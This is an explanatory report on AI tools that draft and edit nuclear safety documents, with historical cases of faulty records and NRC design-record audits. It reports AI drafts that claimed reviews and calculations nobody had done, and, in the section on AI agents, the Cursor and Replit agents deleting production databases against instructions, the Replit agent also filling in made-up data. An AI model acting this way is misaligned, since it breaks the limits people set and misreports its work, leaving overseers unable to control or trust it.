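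When the researchers let the tool retrieve chunks that matched the prompt only loosely, it added features that are common at nuclear plants but had no clear basis in DOME's documents. When they required a very close match, it left out details such as the wind and snow loads. They apparently ran most settings only once, so some of these differences could be chance. Still, a plant that uses such a tool would be wise to record its retrieval settings along with the model and the sources, because changing a setting can change what goes into a safety document.

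The original plan was more demanding than the case study. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, which shares its main title with the case study, Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing the AI's text with DOME's approved safety analysis, section by section. Independent experts would score the AI's text against a checklist, and Department of Energy staff would hold a mock regulatory review. The direct comparison wasn't possible in the case study because it used a new template that didn't match the approved document. The case study also reports no mock review.

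The trial also tested only drafting. Nobody asked the tool to update an approved chapter through a series of design changes, so the results don't show whether repeated edits would cause the cumulative damage that Laban and colleagues measured. The laboratory next plans to use the technology on LOTUS, another reactor test bed. Its plans for early use include new drafts and "structured updates" to documents, and the updates would be closer to editing live records.

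### Licence applications and reviews that never happened

Another group at the same laboratory, Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025), tried using AI to draft requests to change a plant's licence. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* describes their work with past applications to raise reactor power. In one test, the laboratory's in-house model, based on GPT-4o, wrote a passage about the control rod drives at the Farley plant, with the corresponding passages from other plants as examples.

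An expert thought the wording was mostly acceptable, but the draft gave the temperature of the water entering the reactor as 554.2°F, while Farley's application gives 541.1°F. After the researchers supplied pages from Farley's documents, the new draft gave 553.8°F and also cited the wrong edition of the engineering code.

Both drafts also described work that nobody had done. The first said that updated loads were within their limits, although nobody had calculated the loads. The second said that engineers had reviewed the existing design conditions for the effects of the power increase. The examples from other plants contained similar sentences, which were presumably true there. Such a claim is in one way worse than a wrong temperature, which a reviewer can look up, because a reader who believes that a review took place has no reason to carry one out.

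Mapes and colleagues also found four ways a question-answering system could fail. It could retrieve the wrong document, repeat an error in the right one, ignore the documents and answer from its training, or make something up. In an example of the second failure, the model correctly gave a containment design pressure of 54 psig but cited a table that didn't contain it. The plant's safety report had the same mistaken reference, so checking the answer against the report would not have revealed the error.

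On 450 questions about a Farley application, graded by another model, the in-house model scored 58.7 out of 100 without retrieved documents and 52.7 or 46.3 with them, depending on the search method. More advanced models answered up to 100% of questions correctly in limited tests, but small changes to the prompt could produce wrong answers. AI companies have since replaced the models used in these tests and the Idaho ones, but the results show that a model given the right documents may not use them.

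### An agent that screens plant changes

Before making many changes, US nuclear plants must determine under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, whether they need the regulator's approval. The company Nuclearn has built an AI agent for this task. In *Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)*, a presentation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Nuclearn's chief executive, Fox, divides the work into three stages. Staff determine whether the rule applies, then screen the change, and fully evaluate it if needed. Fox says there are about 10 screenings and one full evaluation for every 100 applicability decisions.

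Fox asked Claude Opus 4.1, a general-purpose model, to screen a missed turbine valve test, and it listed four screening questions. According to Fox, the industry guidance has only two, and the model had mixed up different stages of the process. Nuclearn's agent breaks the work into much smaller tasks. It makes more than 80 calls to language models for the first stage alone, and one of its components checks the analysis for oversights.

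Fox calls the first two stages "deployable today" and the full evaluation possible but difficult. The slides come from the company that sells the product and include no error rates. They put the number of reactors using Nuclearn's software at more than 65 but don't give the number using this agent.

The early stages may be easier to automate, but mistakes there can be serious because those stages determine which changes get a closer look. If the agent wrongly concludes that the rule does not apply, the later stages may never happen. Fox also lists finding the latest version of a document as a problem that still needs special handling.

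### What regulators ask for

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators, groups AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. One group consists of systems whose failure could significantly affect safety but whose output people can check before using it, such as tools that help to design or maintain safety systems. AI drafting of safety documents seems to belong in this group, though the paper doesn't list it there.

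For this group, the regulators call for "a robust verification process" for any output, because an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety. They warn that people may come to trust a system that usually works and stop checking it (automation bias). They recommend the simplest suitable technology and note that nobody has a method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. The regulators state that the paper is neither a set of requirements nor guidance, and each remains free to reject a use that another has accepted.

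In May 2026 the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2026) published the results of a regulatory sandbox in which it worked through two possible uses of AI with industry. It concluded that plants could safely pursue a wider range of uses under the existing rules. It also drew lessons about the skills people need, how to provide assurance for AI, and how AI fits into safety cases. The full report, *Regulatory sandboxing accelerating safe and secure deployment of artificial intelligence*, states that it is not a formal regulatory position.

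ONR's revised Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge safety cases, may set firmer expectations. ONR expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. CND Salisbury's *AI & Nuclear Regulation* (2025) summarises a September 2025 New Civil Engineer article, which reported that ONR was considering AI-enhanced drafting of safety assessments as part of the revision. A strategy published by the UK's Nuclear Institute calls for guidance on using generative AI for technical documents and safety cases.

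The US NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* covers the agency's own use of AI, which is separate from what it will accept in documents that plants write with AI.

### The dispute over speed

One reason to speed up nuclear licensing paperwork is its volume. The NRC spent more than 250,000 staff hours reviewing NuScale's application for a small reactor and evaluated about two million pages, according to Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues. AI may already be speeding up the NRC's reviews. Graham (2026) reports this from Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. But faster NRC reviews don't show that AI saves applicants time or that their drafts are accurate.

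The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, opposes this use of AI. Its report *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that licensing documents exist to show that the people responsible for a hazard understand and control it, so producing them faster does not serve that purpose if the people writing them understand less. The institute also argues that language models write convincing text with subtle errors, that automation bias makes these errors hard even for experts to find, and that careful review would probably take longer than writing without AI. In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, it calls on the federal government to ban generative AI from permitting altogether.

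Part of the institute's evidence is weak or dated. It cites a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and contrasts this with the 95 to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. But the test covered isolated facts, not drafting from a plant's documents, and equipment reliability is a different measure from the accuracy of a text. To support its claim about slower work, the institute cites a finding that AI made experienced programmers 19% slower. Programming is a different job, and the analysts in Idaho expected AI to speed up work on safety documents, though neither side has timed people doing that work.

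The institute also relies on a NASA review, which found no substantiated evidence that language models can appropriately generate the arguments in a safety case. The reviewers found no studies that compared the costs of different ways of writing or assessing such arguments, or that measured how automation affects the people who supervise it. The lack of studies is a good reason to be cautious about the claimed savings, but it does not show that the tools fail.

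The objection about understanding is harder to answer, because it would apply even if the drafts had no errors. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, says AI should help workers do more and never replace them. His view doesn't settle how well a worker will understand an analysis that a model wrote. Supporters could reply that engineers already reuse text from older documents and hire contractors to write new ones, and that correcting a flawed draft can teach them a lot about a plant. Search tools might also improve engineers' understanding by making the original calculations easier to find.

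Sinha Roy and colleagues count it as an advantage that a team without nuclear safety specialists produced a useful draft in Idaho. The AI Now Institute would see this as a warning sign. A trial could test the disagreement by having some analysts write a chapter themselves and others correct an AI draft. The researchers could time both groups, count the errors left in each chapter, and then question the analysts about how the plant works.

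## Accidents and failures traced to wrong records

The wrong leak rate in the Idaho draft harmed nobody because nobody used it to run a plant. Other wrong records have stayed in use for years. Four well-documented cases from before AI agents are a gas pipeline explosion, the loss of a military aircraft, a licensing failure at a research reactor, and a family of office scanners that changed digits. The errors arose in different ways, and a check that would have caught one would have missed another.

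### San Bruno: a pipe listed as seamless

On 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline burst under a street in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The gas caught fire, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The pipeline, Line 132, belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which also owns the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

PG&E told investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that the failed pipe was seamless, based on its geographic information system, a database of where its pipes run and what they are made of. The pipe actually had a lengthwise weld and had split along it, which was obvious from the wreckage.

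NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) reports that the fracture began in a short section of pipe with an incomplete lengthwise weld. The flaw would have been visible when workers installed the section in 1956. An engineer who believed the pipe was seamless would have had no reason to worry about a bad seam.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to PG&E's president, points out that the company had not required the database to contain complete and accurate information. PG&E also lacked the installation and test records for this stretch of pipe, so anyone checking the entry would have had little to compare it with.

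A pressure test would probably have exposed the defective weld. In such a test, engineers fill the pipe with water at more than its working pressure and see whether it holds, so the result doesn't depend on the pipe's records. PG&E never pressure-tested this segment. State and federal rules exempted older pipelines from testing, and the NTSB listed those exemptions as a contributing cause.

A correct database entry might not have prevented the explosion. *Error in Pacific Gas & Electric records didn’t affect inspection* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) reports that PG&E's lawyers said the company would not have inspected the line differently if it had known the seam type. The company had an interest in saying so, but the NTSB's findings give the claim some support. PG&E already knew of seam cracks elsewhere on Line 132 and had left them out of its risk assessment. It had also chosen an inspection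 method that could not detect seam defects. The NTSB blamed the accident on the bad weld and on the whole programme for managing the pipeline's condition, which included the database.

### A pressure limit without a reason

PG&E had also lost the reason for one of the line's pressure limits. In 1978 it lowered the maximum from 400 to 390 pounds per square inch (psi) on the stretch that later burst, but no surviving record explained why local staff had chosen 390. In December 2003 it decided the reduction had been a mistake and went back to 400, based on a 1976 memo recording two occasions in 1968 when the line had run at that pressure.

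In a March 2015 draft decision, the California Public Utilities Commission noted that PG&E restored the higher pressure limit one day after someone first questioned the lower one, and one day before a scheduled test of the line. PG&E replied that it had no equipment for holding the two parts of the line at different pressures, so the change on paper had made no practical difference. The commission wasn't persuaded, and it inferred from the missing records that the reduction had been right. It said PG&E should have done a water pressure test before raising the limit.

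An engineer would have the same difficulty with the standby pump if "6.2 bar" on a drawing were the only surviving information. An AI agent asked to resolve the conflict between 390 and 400 could easily make the same choice as PG&E's staff, because the memo is real and seems to support 400, and a search would not find the missing explanation for 390.

The higher limit probably did not cause the rupture by itself. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, the highest pressure recorded at the nearest upstream point just before the failure was 386 psi, which is below both limits. But it was also the highest in seven years, and an incomplete document contributed to it. Electrical work at a terminal 39 miles away had cut power to some pressure instruments, and the valves feeding the line opened fully. The form authorising the work should have listed its steps in order, but it had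 only two entries, "report on daily" and "report off".

The form indicated that the terminal would not work normally but didn't explain how. The NTSB concluded that the control room operators could not have known the extent of the work, and that with the missing information they might have taken precautions. A check for altered values would have found nothing wrong with the form, because the problem was missing information.

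In January 2011, the NTSB urged PG&E to search for "traceable, verifiable, and complete" records of its untested pipelines in populated areas, and to base each line's pressure limit on its weakest component. If PG&E could not find the records, it was to set the limit with a pressure test. The recommendations covered more than 1,800 miles of pipeline. In April 2015, the state commission penalised PG&E $1.6 billion for operating its gas system unsafely. Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties, lists $850 million of this as spending on pipeline safety, $400 million as a credit to customers and $300 million as a fine. The penalty covered much more than record-keeping, so it doesn't measure what the bad records cost.

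### Nimrod: a safety case that was never sound

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire in the air over Helmand, Afghanistan, on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to the British nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave had led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review of 2009.

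Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* summarises the review's finding that the Nimrod had design flaws dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989, each of which was crucial to the accident. Fuel most likely overflowed from a tank while the Nimrod was refuelling from another aircraft.

Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It was supposed to identify hazards such as the fire risks that led to the loss of Nimrod XV230. The Haddon-Cave review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified those risks and that the aircraft would not have been lost.

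The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, so a shortage of time doesn't explain the failure. The review put much of the blame on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believe an aircraft is safe are unlikely to search hard for a hazard that would prove them wrong. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the result as an exercise in documentation rather than analysis, and says the ministry contracted the work out and simply accepted that BAE had done it.

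The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, and the ministry could question the work, so there was at least nominally independent verification. A second review can still be useful, since a reviewer who had traced where leaking fuel could go might have found the hot pipe. But a reviewer who checks only that every section is present and complete can approve a safety case like this one.

Nobody damaged the Nimrod safety case by editing it, so neither a comparison of versions nor stricter control of the file would have helped.

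This example bears more on AI drafting than on AI editing. A safety case written as paperwork reads as if someone had done a proper analysis when nobody had, much like the Idaho drafts that described reviews nobody had done. People wrote this one without AI, but an AI tool would make such a document much easier to produce.

### NRU: two pumps without their backup power

The NRU research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, produced isotopes for medicine. In November 2005 its regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), renewed its licence on the condition that all seven safety upgrades be "fully operational" by the end of the year. One of these was an emergency power supply built to survive hazards such as earthquakes. It was meant to power the other upgraded systems and two of the reactor's eight main cooling pumps.

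Those two pumps were important because of the reactor's layout. In many reactors, some coolant keeps moving after the pumps stop because hot water rises and cooler water sinks. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Regulatory bypass*, this could not happen at NRU because its heat exchangers sat lower than the reactor vessel, so some of the pumps had to keep running.

The operator, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), stated in writing that the required upgrades were complete, and in July 2006 the CNSC renewed the licence for another 63 months. But AECL had never connected the two pumps to the new supply. The CNSC later published a review of the episode by the consultancy Talisman International, which interviewed the people involved and read the correspondence.

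The error lay in what people took "fully operational" to include, not in a mistyped value or a deleted line. The connections needed special motor starters, which AECL had not installed because the reactor's managers did not believe the licence required them. Staff had split the connections off into a separate work package, outside the emergency power upgrade, and the system for tracking the company's commitments didn't list them, the CNSC review found. Someone who counted only the work left inside the upgrade could honestly report it as finished. The licence didn't specify exactly which upgrades it required, according to NucNet's *Lessons Learned Report Into NRU Shutdown Outlines 15 Recommendations*.

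The operators were also in no hurry. Talisman's interviewees said in the CNSC review that the operators considered the pumps' existing power supply highly reliable and wanted to be cautious about changing it. This concern was reasonable, but it should have led to a formal request to change the commitment. Instead, the work dragged on without a deadline.

AECL correctly told the regulator more than once that the connections were incomplete. In reply to an audit in March 2006, it wrote that the upgrades were connected except for the motors of these two pumps, and it repeated this in a letter of 15 June. A safety note in July, the month the licence was renewed, described the supplies as "now being connected". The CNSC review lists all three documents. The regulator did not pursue the matter before renewing the licence, and the consultants CNSC commissioned could not determine why.

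On 5 November 2007, a CNSC inspector based at the site read in an operating manual that the pumps were not connected. AECL confirmed this in writing two days later. According to the CNSC review, AECL acknowledged on 14 November that its 2007 safety analysis report did not match the plant. The operating manual was correct, so someone who read it and knew what the licence said could find the conflict without a walkdown.

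AI search tools might well help with this kind of error. A tool that retrieved every statement about the two pumps' power supply would have found the ones in both the manual and the safety analysis report. It would also have to show both statements, because a model that wrote a single answer from only one of the documents could hide the contradiction.

No accident followed, but AECL kept the reactor shut to connect the pumps, which led to a shortage of medical isotopes. On 12 December 2007, a new law exempted the pump connections from regulatory control for 120 days (Dalton, 2008, *Canadian Regulators Resume Full Oversight Of Research Reactor*). The president of the CNSC, Linda Keen, lost her job the following month.

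### Xerox: scanners that changed digits

In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox office machines changed numbers when scanning pages. HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* reports that the machines changed room dimensions on construction plans. *A New Source of Data Errors* (Higham, 2014) describes another example, in which many 6s became 8s.

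Higham traces the fault to JBIG2, a method of compressing scanned pages. JBIG2 can save space by storing one picture of a character and reusing it wherever a similar shape appears on the page. If the software matches a 6 to a stored 8, it prints the 8.

Here the scan replaced a digit with a different one that was clean, in the right position and in the right typeface. A careful reader normally goes back to the original when a digit is blurred, but this error left no blur. On the drawing for the standby pump, 6.2 bar could become 8.2 bar with no visible sign of the change. An engineer who later searched for every document containing 6.2 would also miss that drawing.

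Anyone could have found the change by comparing the scan with the paper original, even without engineering knowledge. Few people make this comparison, because they expect a scanner's copy to match. An office that throws away the paper after scanning can no longer check.

Xerox's first assurances were also wrong. The company said that users would see the fault only if they had changed the compression and quality settings, and a vice president stated that it did not occur with the factory defaults. Kriesel then reproduced it with those defaults, and Xerox confirmed his result, according to Slashdot's *Xerox Confirms To David Kriesel Number Mangling Occuring On Factory Settings*. Until then, customers who relied on Xerox's statement would have had no reason to check their archives. Kriesel had contacted the company well before he went public, as he notes in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly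 alter numbers in scanned documents*.

Of the four cases, the Xerox scanner fault most resembles an AI agent rewriting a file. In both, a machine rebuilds the whole page when the user expects it to leave the content alone, and the mistakes look as tidy as the correct text. The scanner fault came from one compression method, so Xerox could fix it with a software update once it understood the cause. A language model has no single component that developers can switch off to stop it miscopying numbers, but they can avoid most of the problem by having the agent send patches instead of whole files.

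### Which checks would have worked

The four errors call for different checks, and comparing a document with its own earlier version would have caught only one of them.

| Case | In the record | In reality | Comparison with an earlier version | A check that could have worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Bruno | Seamless pipe | Welded pipe with a flawed seam | Little use, because key installation records were missing | Pressure test |
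| Nimrod | The aircraft is acceptably safe | Fuel could reach a hot pipe | No use, because the argument was never sound | Fresh hazard analysis of the aircraft |
| NRU | All seven upgrades are operational | Two pumps lack the new backup supply | No use, because the claim of completion was wrong from the start | Comparison with the operating manual, or a walkdown |
| Xerox | Altered digits | The digits on the original page | Effective, if the original survives | The same comparison |

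The Xerox case was a failure of integrity, and the Nimrod and NRU cases were failures of correctness, in the terms used for the pump's records. San Bruno is harder to classify because a database entry can be wrong either because someone miscopied a good document or because no good document existed, though the effect on the engineer using the database was the same.

An AI agent that made no editing mistakes would still have left three of these four errors in place, and might have spread them. If asked to write a new inspection plan for Line 132, it could have accurately copied the wrong entry, "seamless", from the database. A later reader who found the word in both the database and the plan might then have taken them for independent sources that confirmed each other.

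### AI agents that damaged live records

The best-documented incidents with AI agents involve business databases. There seems to be no well-documented public case of an agent damaging engineering records at a hazardous plant. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company has little reason to publicise a wrong setpoint that it found in time and can't report one that it hasn't found.

In April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says that the agent had misinterpreted a routine task and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run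 destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

The same command deleted both the database and its backups. A backup protects a record only if whoever can damage the record can't also delete the backup. Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS permanently lost. The OECD entry, an AI-generated summary, mentions significant data loss. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the head of the hosting company helped restore data within an hour of getting involved, although a full reconstruction was expected to take weeks. Neither source is an investigation report like those for San Bruno and NRU, and the most detailed public account is a post by PocketOS's founder.

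An earlier incident comes a little closer to a silent error. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit wiped a database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although the user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). The agent also filled in made-up data, which obscured the loss (OECD, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, 2025), since invented entries are harder to notice than an empty table. The OECD entry calls this a cover-up, but a model can invent data without intending to conceal a mistake.

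Both incidents show that a written instruction doesn't reliably stop an agent that has permission to do the damage. We can learn much less from them about small errors. PocketOS's customers noticed the missing database at once. If the agent had instead changed the return date on one booking in a hundred, the company might have blamed the complaints on customers' mistakes.

### Why case reports give no error rate

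All of these cases became known because something went visibly wrong or somebody happened to look. Investigators examined the records for Line 132 after the pipe burst. They did not sample pipes at random, so their findings can't show how many other entries were wrong or how often a wrong entry leads to an accident.

A wrong record found after an accident is also weaker evidence of the cause than it seems. Suppose a third of the pipes in a company's database have at least one wrong entry. About a third of the pipes that burst will also have one, even if the entries have no effect on the bursts. Showing that wrong entries matter would require finding that they are more common among burst pipes than among the rest, or tracing how a particular entry changed a particular decision. PG&E disputed the second kind of evidence for San Bruno by claiming that it would have inspected the line in the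 same way even with correct records.

Selection also distorts which errors look typical. Investigators and reporters look into explosions and deleted databases, but rarely into a wrong test tolerance that has no consequences. Silent errors will be especially under-represented, because they enter the literature only after someone notices them. An engineer who judged AI agents by the published incidents would therefore prepare mainly for mass deletion and too little for corrupted values.

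Case reports are better at showing that a particular route to failure exists than at showing how common it is. The NRU case shows that a regulator can receive a correct statement in writing and still license a plant on an incorrect one. Measuring how common such mismatches are requires checking records that weren't chosen because of an accident, as US inspectors did at a number of nuclear plants after finding problems at Millstone in Connecticut.

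## What audits of nuclear plant design records found

Northeast Utilities owned Millstone's three reactors in the 1990s. In October 1993 the company reported that Unit 1 had operated outside its design basis during refuelling, because workers had moved more hot fuel into a storage pool than the plant's safety analysis report assumed. A safety analysis report describes a plant's design and analyses its possible accidents, and it is the main document the NRC uses to decide whether to license the plant.

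In August 1995 the NRC received a petition to shut the unit down, according to its notice to all reactor operators, *Reactor Operation Inconsistent with the Updated Final Safety Analysis Report* (1996). *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997) summarises what the company then found when it investigated itself. The safety analysis report contained errors and omissions, and staff did not fully understand how the licensing and design documents depended on each other. The company's procedure for updating the safety analysis report was also faulty, so the report would have become inaccurate even if staff had followed the procedure exactly.

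The company had known for years that its records needed checking. Its subsidiary NNECO, which ran Millstone, told the regulator in a letter that it had already started programmes at Unit 1 to verify setpoints, reconstruct the design basis and check the safety analysis report (NNECO, 1990).

### The 1996 request to every plant

The NRC had known about poor design records since the 1980s, when its inspectors found plants changing equipment without understanding its design basis. *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs* (NRC, 1991), also known as NUREG-1397, surveyed six power companies and a reactor supplier. It found that older plants had a greater need to rebuild their design records, and it advised plants to track small changes together because several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. The standby pump, for example, has a setpoint of 6.2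 bar and 0.2 bar of margin. Two changes that each use up 0.15 bar would be acceptable separately, but together they would make the setpoint too low.

The NRC left most of the repair work to the industry. In 1993 it proposed a letter asking plants to voluntarily describe their programmes, but all but one commenter thought it unnecessary, and the NRC dropped it. The NRC also cut back on large design inspections, partly because a survey had identified them as a burden on plants.

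After Millstone, inspectors found similar problems at other plants. Maine Yankee had assumed a starting pressure of 2.0 psig when it calculated the peak pressure in its containment building during an accident, but its operating limits allowed 3.0 psig. With a starting pressure of 3.0 psig, the calculated peak was higher than the building's design pressure.

On 9 October 1996, the agency sent NRC's *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1996) to the companies that ran the other US plants. Millstone had already received similar demands. The companies had 120 days to explain, under oath:

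- how they controlled changes to the plant's design and configuration
- why they believed that their procedures reflected the design basis
- why they believed that the equipment matched the design basis
- how they found and corrected problems
- how well all of this worked.

The answers were not very reliable evidence about the records. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later reviewed a sample of them covering 42 plants, and no company in the sample indicated that it had reviewed all its safety systems. One company said its plant complied with its design basis, but a 1997 inspection found problems serious enough for enforcement action. Inspectors also found safety problems at plants whose owners had said they had already reviewed the design basis.

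### Checking safety analysis reports against plants

From 25 January to 26 April 1996, NRC inspectors compared parts of the safety analysis reports with the plants themselves during routine inspections. *Final Safety Analysis Report Inspection Results and Planned Improvements* (Taylor, 1996) lists 219 discrepancies, and more than 85% of plants had at least one. About 85% of the discrepancies were minor, and only about 20 seemed likely to require a change to the plant. Eight were serious enough for the NRC to consider stronger enforcement action.

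Some of these discrepancies closely resemble errors that an AI agent could make or leave behind. At Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, the safety analysis report gave 2.2 seconds as the limit for control rods to drop into the reactor. The plant had raised this to 2.7 seconds in its operating limits in 1989, but nobody had updated the report. The report for Haddam Neck, another Connecticut plant, listed two water valves that the plant did not have.

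At Hope Creek in New Jersey, workers had installed 15 pairs of dampers backwards in the ventilation ducts, so the dampers might not have protected safety equipment if a high-pressure pipe broke. Inspectors recorded the problem in 1992 and closed the item after the owner promised to fix it, but the dampers were still backwards in February 1996. Changing the design document to match the installed dampers would have removed the discrepancy without fixing the hazard.

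The 219 discrepancies are only a partial count, because inspectors read just the passages relevant to their inspections. One plant that extensively reviewed its own safety analysis report found several hundred minor discrepancies. Taylor also notes that the safety analysis report contains only a small part of the information behind a plant's design, and that inspectors had found much more serious faults in calculations and modifications at sites such as Millstone and Haddam Neck.

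### Thirteen years of design-basis issues

NUREG-1275 Volume 14, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report on the causes of design-basis problems, covers a longer period. It uses the term "design-basis issue" for a condition that plants had to report because it left the plant seriously degraded, in a state nobody had analysed, outside its design basis, or in a situation its procedures didn't cover.

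The NRC's researchers read every event report for 1997 and picked out those that met the definition. They searched a database for reports from 1985 to 1996, after confirming that the same search nearly matched their manual review for 1997. If an issue affected two reactors, they counted it twice. Plants reported more than 3,100 issues over the 13 years, and the number changed sharply from year to year.

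| Year | Issues reported | NRC activity at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 155 | Before the new inspections of safety systems |
| 1988 | 254 | Wide use of those inspections, which began in 1987 |
| 1995 | 194 | Fewer large design inspections |
| 1996 | 377 | Inspections and requests for information after Millstone |
| 1997 | 563 | More design inspections, and reviews by the plants themselves |

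The 563 issues in 1997 made up 29% of that year's 1,975 event reports. Errors in the original design contributed to 70% of the issues, deficient procedures to 28%, human error to 23%, poor control of work to 15% and plant modifications to 14%. These figures total more than 100% because plants often gave several causes for one issue.

None of these categories is specific to editing errors, so the study doesn't measure how often people damage a document while revising it. A miscopied number could fall under human error or deficient procedures, which both include many other kinds of mistake. The researchers also left out some improper setpoint calculations, although a wrong setpoint is one of the errors that matter most here. The figures can't provide an error rate per page or per number, because plant operators differed in what they thought they had to report and nobody counted the documents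 or calculations checked.

### How dangerous the issues were

Most of the issues posed little danger. The researchers screened 449 of the 563 for risk, leaving out those about earthquakes and fire because the methods for estimating those risks were too uncertain. They classed 99 issues, or 22%, as potentially significant. That share is probably too high, since the screening used general lists of important equipment instead of a risk analysis of each plant. In 86 of the 99 cases, the equipment might have failed under certain conditions but had not. In all 99, the plant did not need the affected equipment while the problem existed.

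Three of the five accident precursors that the NRC identified for 1997 involved design-basis issues. A precursor is an event or condition that would create at least a one-in-a-million chance of damage to the reactor core. One of the three, at St. Lucie 1 in Florida, involved the setpoint that controlled when the emergency cooling system would start reusing water that had already passed through the reactor. The setpoint was wrong in the unsafe direction.

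These figures show that a few design-basis issues had serious consequences for safety, but they don't establish that such issues were especially dangerous. With only five precursors, design-basis issues would account for at least three about 14% of the time even if they were no more likely than other reported events to be precursors.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concluded that design faults found through operating experience added only limited risk. It recommended narrowing the reporting rules, which it said would reduce paperwork without affecting safety. This is a reasonable argument for requiring fewer reports, but a weaker one for checking fewer records, because an engineer usually can't tell whether an error is minor before finding it.

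### Why a low count can be misleading

The number of reported issues more than tripled between 1985 and 1997, but plant designs probably didn't get much worse. Original design errors contributed to about 394 of the 1997 issues. Most of those errors must already have existed in 1985, when plants reported only 155 issues of all kinds. Any original design error found in 1997 at one of the 44 oldest plants, licensed between 1964 and 1974, had gone undiscovered for at least 23 years.

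Part of the increase may have come from plants reporting problems they previously would not have reported. Between 1990 and 1993, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found 620 design-basis issues in 75 inspections of electrical systems. When NRC researchers compared those findings with the event reports, many seemed to be missing from the reports. A low count of reported issues can therefore mean that people didn't look for problems or didn't report the ones they found.

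The researchers also compared each plant's number of issues from 1995 to 1997 with the hours the NRC spent inspecting its engineering. The correlation was 0.73, which is fairly strong, but it doesn't prove that inspections caused the reports. The NRC sends more inspectors to plants that already seem to have problems, and older plants had both more inspections and more issues. The researchers left out plants with five or fewer issues, the plants that matter most for deciding whether a low count is reassuring.

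Twenty plants reported no design-basis issues in 1997, and 13 of them had less than the median number of inspection hours. This is weak evidence by itself, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than one time in ten. The NRC's comprehensive design inspections at four of the 20 plants are a better test. The inspection teams recorded some potential issues that they left open for further review.

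Pilgrim, a plant in Massachusetts, reported 21 issues from 1990 to 1997, 17 of them in 1997. Many of those came directly from a detailed NRC inspection conducted after the plant had finished its own review of the design basis.

Plants also had a reason not to search thoroughly for issues. Most plants with many issues in 1997 had previously received good engineering ratings from the NRC, sometimes apparently because inspectors had checked less. After a thorough inspection, a plant often reported more issues and then received a lower rating, and some plants came under closer supervision as a result.

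### An AI agent with no reported errors

The same reasoning applies to a company that reports no errors from its AI agent. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 edits a year and 1% of them, or 20, are wrong. Engineers recheck 40 of the edits against the source documents and catch three-quarters of the errors in those. They would find 0.3 errors a year on average, and none at all in about three years out of four.

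The company's report would be more useful if it included how many edits people checked, how they chose them and how long they spent. The NRC's researchers did something similar when they divided each plant's engineering inspection hours by its number of issues and found a median of 135 hours per issue. This ratio helps distinguish a plant with few problems from one with few inspections, but it doesn't measure how long it takes to find an error, because the count includes issues that were found in other ways.

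A company should also expect reported errors to rise when it starts checking more carefully. If its managers treat the rise as proof that the agent has become worse, or rate the team lower for finding the errors, people will have the same incentive to check less carefully.

The comparison with nuclear plants is too pessimistic in one way. A company can look for an agent's accidental changes by comparing each edited file with its baseline. This should be much easier than finding the plants' original design errors, which had no correct earlier version to compare with.

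Event reports record how plants found 357 issues in 1997. Plants found 119 of these, or a third, by luck, when someone came across the issue during routine work or something went wrong in operation. A company that relies on luck to find its agent's mistakes will find some of them, but it will have little control over when.

### Engineering inspections today

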